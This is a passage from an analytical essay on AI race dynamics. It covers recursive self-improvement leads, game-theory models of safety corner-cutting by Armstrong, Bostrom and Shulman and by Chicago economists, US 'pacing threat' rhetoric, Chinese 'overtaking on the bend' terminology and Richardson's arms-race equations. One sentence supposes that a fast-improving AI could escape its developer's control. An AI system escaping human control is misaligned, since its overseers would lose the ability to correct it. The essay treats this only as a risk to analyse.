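The lead is still three months long, however, and the rival will reach 1 at month 21 unless something stops it. To make its victory permanent, the leader has to use those three months to, for example, disable the rival's data centres or gain a military advantage that the rival can't undo. Recursive self-improvement could therefore provide a prize and something close to a finish line, but possibly only for a country willing to take the kind of action that Arbel and Tokson warn about. The lead would also lengthen in time if each improvement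 helped the leader more than its followers, for instance because the leader kept its best models to itself.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would be so explosive. Most technologies meet diminishing returns, and each further improvement in AI models has so far required multiplying the compute. An AI doing research would still have to wait for chips, factories and electricity, and China is strong in building power supplies. Abiri gives a weaker answer to the claim that recursive improvement rewards whoever moves first. He argues that countries that regulated chemical weapons and biotechnology early were not left at a disadvantage, but chemical weapons don't help to design their successors, as AI would in recursive improvement.

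Alexander objects that winning would be most dangerous under the same conditions that make it most valuable. Developers would have no time to test and correct a system that improved so quickly, so the winner might lose control of its own AI.

Several kinds of evidence could decide between the two sides. One is how long the second developer takes to match the first. If that gap grows as AI does more of the research, faster research is lengthening leads, but if it stays at a few months, rivals are copying quickly enough to keep up. Another is how much faster a laboratory advances when it hands more research to AI without adding chips. A small gain would support the view that hardware limits the pace of progress. A third is whether rivals can still copy models that a company uses only internally. They learnt from o1 because OpenAI released it, and they can't collect answers from a model they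 can't access, though they might steal it. The steady gap of a few months supports the sceptics' view, but it comes mostly from a period when people still did most AI research.

Leaks also affect how much developers want to race. In an extreme version of Gan's model, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, so each slows to the pace that all of them would choose together. They take 69 months to make the progress that three racing laboratories make in 18. Real companies publish late and keep a lot secret, so they still have a reason to race.

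### A model of teams that cut corners

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race assumes there is a finish line. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used the model to ask how much safety competitors would give up to cross that line first. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, long before the present competition between AI companies.

In the model, *n* teams try to build the first true AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

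A team gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark about China implies an enmity close to 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *d*, raises that chance by *d*/μ, and beating an equally careful rival instead of losing to it is worth *s* × *e*. But whenever the team would have won anyway, it now runs *d* more risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

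*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

up to the maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. Team A's capability is 1.6 and team B's is 1.2.

If neither team knows this, both choose a safety level of 2 / (1 × 2), which is 1. A wins by 0.6 to 0.2, and no disaster occurs.

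If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half that capability. Team A, with a capability of 1.6, chooses 0.8, and Team B, with 1.2, chooses 0.6. Team A still wins, but with a 20% chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, A knows that B is only 0.4 behind. B would rather win with almost no precautions than let A succeed, so A has to cut its safety to 0.4. This gives A a score of 1.2, which B could match only by taking no precautions at all. A wins again, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

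More information made A less careful here because it showed A how close its rival was. If B's capability had been only 0.5, the same information would have let A relax and take full precautions. Averaged over all possible capabilities, however, knowing everything is more dangerous than knowing nothing. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

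| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams generally raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win. A team then has less to lose from a danger that matters only if it wins, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than skimping on safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

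Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects. They warned that secrecy, which could lower the risk in some cases, makes trust harder to build.

The conclusion about information depends on the teams choosing once and never reacting to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two companies that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If they can see each other stop immediately, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out slowly, both may race on until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a company that only partly trusts its rival may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which lets companies slow down and speed up again, adds that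 hidden internal AI models make restraint harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. Knowing whether a rival has stopped can therefore be useful, even though knowing how capable it is can be dangerous.

### The Chicago model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays arrival but lowers the chance of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe. In the model, companies believe that being first is enormously valuable, and doom hurts all of them whoever causes it.

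When more companies split the industry's resources, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom. Competition encourages AI companies to cut corners, though it often serves consumers well in other industries.

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but companies still race because "other firms are racing", as Dziuda explained in an account of the work by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches. A catastrophe would affect a company even if it had stayed out, so it may as well try to win.

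An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it safely, and doom is a loss of 20 for everyone. If company B races alone, the chance of doom is 30%, so company A expects to lose 6. If A joins, the chance rises to 40%. Even the winner then expects to lose 2, since a 60% chance of gaining 10 is worth 6 and a 40% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 8. A has an even chance of winning, so it expects to lose 5 by joining, which is still better than losing 6 by staying out. If neither company raced, neither would lose anything.

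*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the even bleaker conclusion that players will race however large the catastrophe is. In the example, this would be true if A thought that its own participation added nothing to the danger, because its expected loss from catastrophe would then be the same whether it raced or not. With the numbers above, A's participation does add to the danger, and A would do better to stay out if the loss from catastrophe were 40 instead of 20.

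The Chicago model suggests one reason the heads of AI companies warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions building it. Bueno de Mesquita said that such calls need not be "acts of public-minded restraint". A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. This may be part of the explanation, but a company might also want rules that keep out newcomers, and a model in which having fewer competitors improves safety gives it a respectable argument for such rules. The model also implies that a company should care whom a rule binds. Altman's opposition to vetting AI systems before release would conflict less with his earlier support for regulation if he had come to see his main rivals as Chinese companies beyond the reach of American law.

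The Oxford and Chicago models agree that competition can make everyone less safe, but they differ about when. In the Oxford model, by Armstrong and colleagues, there is an exception in which extra teams lower the risk, because capabilities are assigned by chance and a larger field is more likely to include a very strong team. The Chicago model has no such benefit, because companies divide a fixed pool of resources and each gets less as their number grows. The models also differ on whether competitors could all prefer to avoid the race. This can't happen in the Oxford model, where teams can't leave AI unbuilt and disaster, the worst outcome, has a payoff of 0. It can happen in the Chicago model, where doom counts as a loss.

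The two models also differ on how strength affects risk. In the Oxford model, making capability matter more always reduces the risk, because a team gains less by skimping on safety. In the Chicago model, giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes AGI safer if there are few companies and doom more likely if there are many. A government that restricted computing power could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on how many companies were competing. The Chicago paper describes possible benefits from mergers and from a cautious public AI project.

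Neither result about the number of competitors holds in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which disaster strikes if activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn later co-wrote the Chicago paper, so the difference comes from the models' assumptions rather than from a dispute between schools. Nobody has yet measured which assumptions best fit the AI industry.

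The models' results differ less on restraint by one company. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a company that credibly commits to going slowly should cause its rivals to slow down too. In his main calculations, Gan also finds that rivals generally slow down, but only part of the way, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

People playing such a game do not respond to danger quite as the formulas suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later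 round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players did not know in advance when it would end.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's behavior, as players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence was weaker. A game with a private risk and small stakes can't show how AI executives would behave when facing a shared catastrophe, but it suggests that people may copy a rival's haste even when the danger is high.

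### Talking a race into existence

If developers respond to what they believe their rivals are doing, talk of a race can be dangerous even when there isn't one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) made this argument early. It separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race, such as an incentive to cut corners. The narrative alone can make countries see each other as opponents when they need to agree on safety. It can also start a race, because a government that hears a rival announce one has reason to prepare for it.

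The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) published a similar warning the following year. It argued that the real danger was countries rushing unsafe AI into use because they believed they were in a race, rather than any country falling behind. Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They connect it with what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, another sees this as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less secure. Each new investment in AI then seems to confirm that the race was already real.

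These warnings don't show that governments could end the competition by describing it differently. In 2017 China published its plan to lead the world in AI, and companies would still compete for customers if nobody used the word "race". Some experts also see danger in going slowly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the greater threat comes from the race or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Anyone more worried about that period has a reason to want it short.

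Describing AI competition as a race can make it easier to defend accepting safety risks for the sake of speed. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the armed forces that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Whether he is right about the risks depends on how long a lead would last and how likely the AI is to go wrong, and the race metaphor provides no evidence about either.

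## China as the Pentagon's "pacing threat"

In June 2025, seven months before Hegseth told the armed forces that speed wins, he told a House subcommittee that "our pacing threat is communist China" (Taipei Times, 2025). He meant that China was the rival the armed forces had to keep up with. American defence officials had been describing China this way for about five years.

The phrase "pacing threat" is easy to misread because the verb "pace" can mean walking at a steady speed or setting the speed for somebody else. In a September 2021 commentary for NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, Shigeo Kikuchi noted that some Japanese translators had chosen the first meaning and described a steadily approaching threat. He thought the second was correct. A pacing threat is the country that American planners imagine fighting when they decide which weapons, units and bases they need.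 As that country's forces improve, the planners raise their requirements.

### From submarines to China

In an older, narrower use, the phrase referred to a weapon. In 1999 the Pentagon's Joint Staff studied how many attack submarines the Navy needed. It concluded that the Navy should have 18 of the new Virginia class by 2015 to counter the "technologically pacing threat", which was then Russia's Akula-class submarine.

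Army planners applied the phrase to whole countries in 2018, when they published a concept for fighting a major war in 2028. They chose Russia as the pacing threat for the time being, but expected China to replace it because China was modernising so quickly. They also judged the two countries' forces similar enough for the Army to switch from one to the other without starting again. Kikuchi concluded that planners choose a pacing threat, and that a country doesn't become one just by being strong or hostile.

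Andrew Latham, a political scientist at Macalester College, traced the phrase's use for China to at least 2020 in an article that Asia Times republished in October 2025. Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary at the time, had used it in a speech in Honolulu. Lloyd Austin, Joe Biden's defence secretary, then made it a fixed part of the Pentagon's vocabulary. At his Senate confirmation hearing on 19 January 2021, Austin called Russia a major adversary but China the pacing threat. In his written answers, he limited the claim to most, but not all, areas of defence. He later applied this planner's term much more broadly, saying that only China could challenge the United States "economically, technologically, politically and militarily".

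### Threat or challenge?

Austin and his staff also said "pacing challenge", at first without distinguishing it from "pacing threat". But in November 2021 the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, said that the department viewed China as a pacing challenge and not a pacing threat, although China was developing forces that could endanger its neighbours. He added that competition did not have to mean conflict (Vergun, 2021, *China Remains 'Pacing Challenge' for U.S., Pentagon Press Secretary Says*).

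The Biden administration kept to the milder word "challenge" in its 2022 National Defense Strategy, the document in which each administration ranks the dangers the armed forces should prepare for. The strategy called China the "overall pacing challenge for U.S. defense planning", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?* It called Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, an "acute threat". The United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy* describes the two labels as a way of separating a long-term problem from an urgent one.

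Kirby's distinction did not last. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares recent strategies, reports that the Biden administration called China a "pacing threat" in 2022. Hegseth went back to "threat" in 2025.

In *Defining Pacing Threats and Challenges to Homeland Defense and Security*, Carlson, Bouffard and Burke (2024) found that officials had used "pacing threat" and "pacing challenge" interchangeably without ever codifying them. They proposed working definitions in which a pacing challenge is an adversary that poses a long-term risk to American influence and power, while a pacing threat is a more immediate and consequential military danger. They kept "acute threat" for something more urgent still, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These definitions would make official statements easier to compare. But they sort rivals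 by urgency and seriousness, and omit the idea that a pacing rival's progress determines how fast the planner has to move.

### Keeping pace in AI

Austin applied the phrase to AI in July 2021, at a Washington conference held by the national AI commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. He said that in AI, as in many other fields, "China is our pacing challenge". According to VOA's *Pentagon Racing to Stay Ahead of China in Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and to Chinese discussion of using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. But he also said that American military AI had to protect rights, privacy and safety.

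His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, introduced the Pentagon's Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy in November 2023. Wang reports in *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US 'decision advantage' in China competition* that she said the department would "keep doing more, safely and swiftly" because of its competition with China, "our pacing challenge", and that the United States was not seeking an AI arms race. Hicks also had a reason for adopting AI that did not depend on China, which was that it could help commanders make faster and more accurate decisions. Even so, her two remarks are consistent only if China does not plan in the same way, because otherwise the two countries are in an arms race even if neither wanted one.

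### What happened to the phrase in 2026

The second Trump administration at first used the phrase more strongly than the Biden administration had. According to CSIS, classified interim guidance from March 2025 reportedly called China "the Department's sole pacing threat" and a Chinese seizure of Taiwan its "sole pacing scenario".

The Pentagon's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, dated 23 January 2026, uses neither "pacing threat" nor "pacing challenge". It puts defending the American homeland first and deterring China second, "through strength, not confrontation". It says that the United States does not want to dominate or humiliate China, and that a "decent peace" is possible. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in Seoul that the aim was to end "needless confrontation", according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*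 Trump was negotiating over trade with Xi Jinping while officials drafted the strategy, and arguments about China reportedly delayed its release.

Despite its softer language, the strategy describes China as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century and warns of the "speed, scale, and quality" of its military build-up. The old phrase seems to have survived in budget papers. Army Recognition's *US boosts Indo-Pacific defense spending by $11.7 billion as China's military grows* (2026) reported that the April budget request still identified China as the primary pacing threat. But Hegseth did not use the phrase in the written statement he gave senators in May in support of that budget.

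In March, Colby (2026) told senators in *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy* that American forces must be able to "pace to this challenging standard". He meant that they must be able to defeat any attack along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Unlike a pacing threat, this standard is a task rather than a country. It still gets harder to meet as China's forces improve, but a military that only has to stop an invasion may not need to match the invader in everything.

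The memo in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026) uses "pace" in another sense. Its unclassified text does not mention China. It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI, and another gives the department's three million personnel access to leading American AI models. Every military department and command had to choose at least three projects of its own to "fast-follow" the seven, and the department's AI office was to rank the rest of the "pack" by speed and impact. Like pacemakers in running, the seven projects go ahead of the others to help them move faster.

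Hegseth also ordered that the newest AI models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. The department therefore has to keep up with American companies' releases, whatever China is doing. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. Hicks had denied seeking an AI arms race, but Hegseth, in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace, referred to one as an accepted fact.

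### A rival that sets the speed

A pacing threat sets a minimum speed for the planner, who is supposed to match it or go faster, whereas a pace car sets a maximum speed for the cars behind it. Pacemakers in running help the runners behind them and then usually drop out, but China has no reason to do either. The planner can choose a different pacing threat, as the Army expected to do when it named Russia, but can't tell the rival to slow down. In 2026, employees of AI companies used "pacing" to mean deliberate restraint, which is almost the opposite of the Pentagon's meaning.

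If both countries plan this way, they can speed each other up without any outside cause. Suppose countries A and B each have a military strength of 100, and each plans to be 10% above the other's last observed level. A builds up to 110, B responds by building up to 121, A then builds up to 133.1, and so on.

| | A's level | B's level |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 110 | 121 |
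| After round 2 | 133 | 146 |
| After round 3 | 161 | 177 |
| After round 4 | 195 | 214 |

Once the process is under way, each country's forces grow by 21% per full round, because 1.1 times 1.1 is 1.21. After four rounds, both have roughly doubled their forces. B is 10% ahead only because it moved last, and A is about to respond. An official in either country could truthfully say that their country was only keeping a modest margin over a rival growing alarmingly fast.

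Growth depends on the product of the two sides' targets. If A wants 110% of B's level and B is content with 90% of A's, the product is 0.99, which is below 1, so both forces slowly shrink. A standard like Colby's could keep the product below 1 even when the attacker is ambitious. If the attacker wants one and a half times the defender's forces, but the defender can hold the islands with 60% of the attacker's, the product is 0.9 and the build-up dies down.

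Overestimating a rival can have the same effect as trying to get ahead of it. If A and B want only to match each other but each overestimates the other by 10%, they build exactly the forces in the table. The United States made a much bigger mistake in the late 1950s, when many American officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States had more than that, and went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

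### When a build-up settles down

Real countries don't grow by 21% a round forever, since arms cost money and voters get tired of paying for them. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in France during the First World War, included this restraint in a pair of equations. They appear in his book *Arms and Insecurity*, which came out in 1960, after his death:

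dx/dt = *k*y − *a*x + *g*

dy/dt = *l*x − *b*y + *h*

x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, for example their annual military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. *a* and *b* measure how much each country is held back by the burden of its own arms, which Richardson called "fatigue and expense". *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

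The build-up settles at a steady level if *a* × *b* is greater than *k* × *l*, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. If *k* × *l* is greater, and both countries have some grievance, spending keeps growing until something outside the equations stops it, such as bankruptcy, an agreement or a war.

Suppose that each country adds $20 billion a year to its military budget for every $100 billion its rival spends, cuts $25 billion for every $100 billion it spends itself, and adds another $5 billion because of old grievances. Then *k* and *l* are 0.20, *a* and *b* are 0.25, and *g* and *h* are 5. When both countries spend $50 billion, each adds $15 billion and cuts $12.5 billion, so both budgets grow by $2.5 billion a year. At $100 billion, each adds and cuts $25 billion, so spending stays level. If *k* and *l* rise to 0.24, the budgets level off at $500 billion instead, and if they rise to 0.26,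 the budgets keep growing.

Small changes in how nervously countries react can therefore have enormous effects when the two sides of the condition are close.

Two sides that each plan to be 10% ahead of the other always fail Richardson's condition unless some other restraint applies. Suppose A closes a fraction *c* of the gap between its present level and its target each year. Then dx/dt = *c*(1.1y − x), so *k* is 1.1*c* and *a* is *c*. If B does the same at its own speed, *k* × *l* is 1.21 times *a* × *b* whatever the two speeds are, so moving slowly delays the growth but doesn't prevent it.

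Richardson found that his equations closely fitted the military spending of Europe's rival alliances from 1909 to 1913, but those years gave him only four annual increases. Later researchers who tried the equations on American and Soviet spending got mixed results, partly because military budgets also depend on domestic politics. The equations are more useful for showing what makes a build-up unstable than for predicting one. They suggest a reason to worry about AI in particular. Missiles earn nothing, so their cost limits a build-up, whereas companies can sell the AI models that armed forces also use. If sales pay for much of the build-up, this restraining effect of cost, called fatigue, may be weaker than it was with missiles.

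### A useful yardstick?

Defenders of the phrase would object that American planners use China as a yardstick rather than following a formula, and that a department that buys ships and aircraft years in advance needs a yardstick. Kikuchi quotes an argument that planners should prepare for what a rival could do without waiting to learn what it wants, because a country's intentions can change in a moment but its capabilities take years to change. On this view, calling China a pacing threat does not mean calling it an enemy or predicting a war. Planners have also long assumed that forces able to handle the most capable opponent can handle weaker ones, which they call "lesser included" threats.

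A pacing threat can also help officials reject competing priorities. The Marine Corps treated China's naval power as its pacing threat, accepted a supporting role against Russia, scrapped its tank companies, and put more money into anti-ship missiles. Hicks had warned in 2020 that when money is short, the Pentagon tends to cut research because cutting existing units meets more resistance, and that it ends up with obsolete forces. Naming a demanding future opponent makes the research easier to defend. But the Army's plans and exercises up to 2020 dealt mainly with Russia, although the first Trump administration's 2018 defence strategy had listed China first. The Army had good reasons, since much of its work was in Europe, but its focus on Russia also suggests that each service could choose the pacing threat that suited its existing priorities.

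The phrase also doesn't specify when American forces should be ready. RealClearWorld's *War by Timeframe* (2021) argued that a limited budget could not make those forces as strong as possible in every period at once, so Washington had to bet on when a war over Taiwan was most likely. Latham made the related criticism that a fleet or missile designed to outpace China in 2035 is no help in a crisis in 2025, and that concentrating on China may leave the United States unprepared for trouble from Russia, Iran or North Korea.

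A rival's progress is harder to measure in AI than in shipbuilding. Analysts can count warships under construction in satellite images, but the images can't show how capable an unreleased model is or whether an army is using it well. A story like Altman's about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" could make Americans think they have to go faster, even if it is false. An underestimate of China's progress would have the opposite effect. Even an accurate estimate would give planners only the rival's speed, which might be too fast for the rival's own safety.

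Latham may have overestimated China's position in AI. He wrote that China seemed to be gaining the upper hand in "data, design and decision", and cited a think tank's finding that it was well ahead in most critical technologies. But seven months later Anthropic, which had an incentive to stress the Chinese threat, estimated that China's best models were a few months behind America's. Latham's claims about manufacturing were better supported. American shipbuilders lack workers and modern yards, while China launches warships faster than the United States has in decades.

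Latham (2025), in *US leaders view China as a 'pacing threat'*, asked in the second half of the title whether Washington had enough stamina to last the race. He doubted this would be easy, because elections, tight budgets and public scepticism about military spending make it harder for a democracy to sustain a long effort. He wanted the United States to rebuild its industry and respond faster rather than match China "ship for ship".

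The weariness that worries Latham is also what keeps a build-up under control in Richardson's equations. In the earlier example, both countries settled at $100 billion. If the United States tires more easily, so that its fatigue is 0.35 while China's stays at 0.25, American spending settles at about $47 billion and Chinese spending at about $58 billion. Both countries spend far less than before, but the United States spends less than China, which a planner who has to keep up with a pacing threat would count as failure.

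## "Overtaking on the bend" and other Chinese racing terms

American planners who call China a pacing threat describe a rival coming up from behind. Chinese officials and commentators often describe the same competition from the follower's position. One of their favourite expressions is 弯道超车 (*wandao chaoche*), "overtaking on the bend". A car that can't pass on a straight may manage it on a bend, where the leader has to brake. In a newer variant, 换道超车 (*huandao chaoche*), "overtaking by changing lanes", the follower passes by taking a different route.

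### On the bend

Cars get closer together in bends because they slow down. A car one second behind another is about 83 metres back on a straight at 300 kilometres an hour, but only 22 metres back in a corner at 80. The follower still has to do something better than the leader, such as braking later, but has less ground to make up. On ordinary roads, overtaking on a bend is dangerous, and Chinese traffic law forbids it.

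Officials in the inland province of Hunan used the phrase during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when they hoped to gain on richer provinces. Xi Jinping applied it to technology in his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* on 19 April 2016. One English version of the speech translates the phrase as "overtaking on a twisting road". Xi called China's dependence on other countries for core technology its "greatest hidden danger". He said an internet company that bought its critical components abroad was like a house built on somebody else's foundation. He thought China had the best chance in fields where everyone was at the same starting line, including disruptive technologies, and that it might go from "running at their heels" to running level or ahead in those fields.

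Xi also recalled that China had missed the industrial revolution and suffered for it after the Opium War. Chinese people know this lesson as 落后就要挨打, "those who fall behind get beaten". Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces the saying to a 1931 remark by Stalin, which Mao adapted in 1956. It argues that the saying made slowing down unthinkable for Chinese policymakers.

The Chinese military has used the phrase "overtaking on the bend" for AI. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee, 2023) quotes the director of its science and technology commission, who thought AI might let China overtake more advanced militaries in this way. Lee found that Chinese analysts at the time were much gloomier about what their forces could do with AI.

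### Changing lanes

Overtaking by changing lanes, unlike overtaking on a bend, does not depend on something slowing the leader down. Chinese industry's favourite example is the electric car. Foreign carmakers had spent a century improving petrol engines and gearboxes, but much of that experience was of little use for batteries and electric motors.

In March 2022 Zhu Huarong, chairman of the carmaker Changan, called for the whole industry to overtake by changing lanes. Later that month Miao Wei, a former industry minister, told an electric vehicle forum that one lesson of China's success was to seize the opportunity to "overtake by changing lanes" (换道超车) offered by battery-powered cars, as the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba reported. An English report of the same forum, 42how's *Miao Wei*, described the industry's success as "curve overtaking", so people don't always distinguish the two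 expressions.

Economists at Peking University treat lane-changing as a type of industrial development. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *中国新能源汽车何以实现换道超车* ("How China's new energy vehicles overtook by changing lanes"), concluded that the industry had "basically" done so, and credited both market forces and a government that changed its industrial policy as the industry grew. Twelve of the world's 20 largest sellers of battery-electric cars in 2022 were Chinese. But the car commentator Vic, in *Successful overtaking on a bend, how many marathons left to go?*, warned that strong sales had made people think Chinese companies had already overtaken their rivals in every respect.

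In AI, the usual example of changing lanes is open models, which anyone can download and run. *Chinese innovation overtakes by changing lanes*, an article from the Beijing business school CKGSB that China Daily published on 5 August 2026, distinguishes changing lanes from catching up on the same track. American companies mostly keep their models private and sell access to them, whereas the developers of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen release theirs and earn money from hosting and customising them.

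Releasing open models is more a different way of doing business than a different technology. Chinese developers still train the same general kind of model as their American rivals and still need advanced chips. They also weren't alone in releasing open models, since Meta was releasing its Llama models before DeepSeek became famous. Electric cars made some of the leading carmakers' old skills worthless, but open models don't make OpenAI's or Anthropic's skills worthless.

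Chips are harder to bypass. American export controls have the opposite effect of a bend because they slow the car behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators agreed in July 2026 that further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, China may eventually make the chips it needs, but until then its developers have to manage with fewer.

### A slowdown seen from behind

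A leading developer can see a general slowdown as neutral if everyone keeps their place, but the follower loses a chance to overtake. Suppose American AI scores 100 on some scale, Chinese AI scores 96, and each gains one point a month at full speed. China is then four months behind. The table shows what their scores would be a year later.

| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
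| Both at full speed | 112 | 108 | 4 |
| Only the US slows, to half speed | 106 | 108 | −2 |
| Both slow to half speed | 106 | 102 | 4 |
| The US slows to half speed, China to a quarter | 106 | 99 | 7 |

If only the United States slows, China overtakes it, as a car might on a bend. If both slow equally, the gap stays at four points, as it would between two cars under a virtual safety car. At half speed, though, China would need eight months to cover it. In the last line, the United States slows, but chip controls slow China even more.

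The example leaves out how much Chinese developers learn from American models. If they mostly follow American work, an American slowdown would slow them too, and China might not overtake. The example also leaves out safety. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI could gain from a joint slowdown even if it stayed in second place. But it would have reason to ask for a concession such as more chips, or for a rule that narrowed the gap, as a Formula One safety car does. American negotiators would probably resist either, because the United States would lose some of its lead.

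### How China officially describes the competition

Chinese diplomats prefer to talk about cooperation. After Trump visited China in May 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together to develop and govern the technology (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi has called for a global framework for AI governance and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

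Officials and scholars often sound more competitive when addressing a Chinese audience. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi described AI as vital to winning the global technology contest, according to IMD's *China got AI right but did we get China right*. Yu (2026), who heads a government research institute, refers to the "competitive landscape" of AI in the title of an article for the Communist Party journal Qiushi, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*. The scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, wanted China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure "in the early stages of this competition" to get other countries to adopt its AI.

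These statements can be partly reconciled. A government can compete hard and still object when a rival tries to stop it from competing. In 2016 Xi complained about dependence, which a country can end without beating its rivals. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said both governments want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

But Xi also told his audience to concentrate on "climbing the strategic commanding heights", which implies a position that only some countries can hold. A country that is behind has reason to call for openness, just as one that is ahead has reason to impose export controls. If China took a clear lead, its willingness to share its best models and accept common rules would be a better test of the official position than its diplomats' current statements.

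China's caution about AI may also depend on how far behind its leaders think it is. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that since 2017 the balance between controlling AI and promoting growth had shifted with the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position. American measures to widen the gap could therefore make Beijing less willing to slow down.

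### "Cold War playbook"

On 12 September 2026, two months after employees of AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing AI development, eventually in coordination with China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on Chinese companies' distillation of American models.

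The harshest reply came the next day from Global Times, a state-run tabloid known for its nationalism. Its commentary circulated online as Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), or "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) translates the last phrase as "Cold War playbook".

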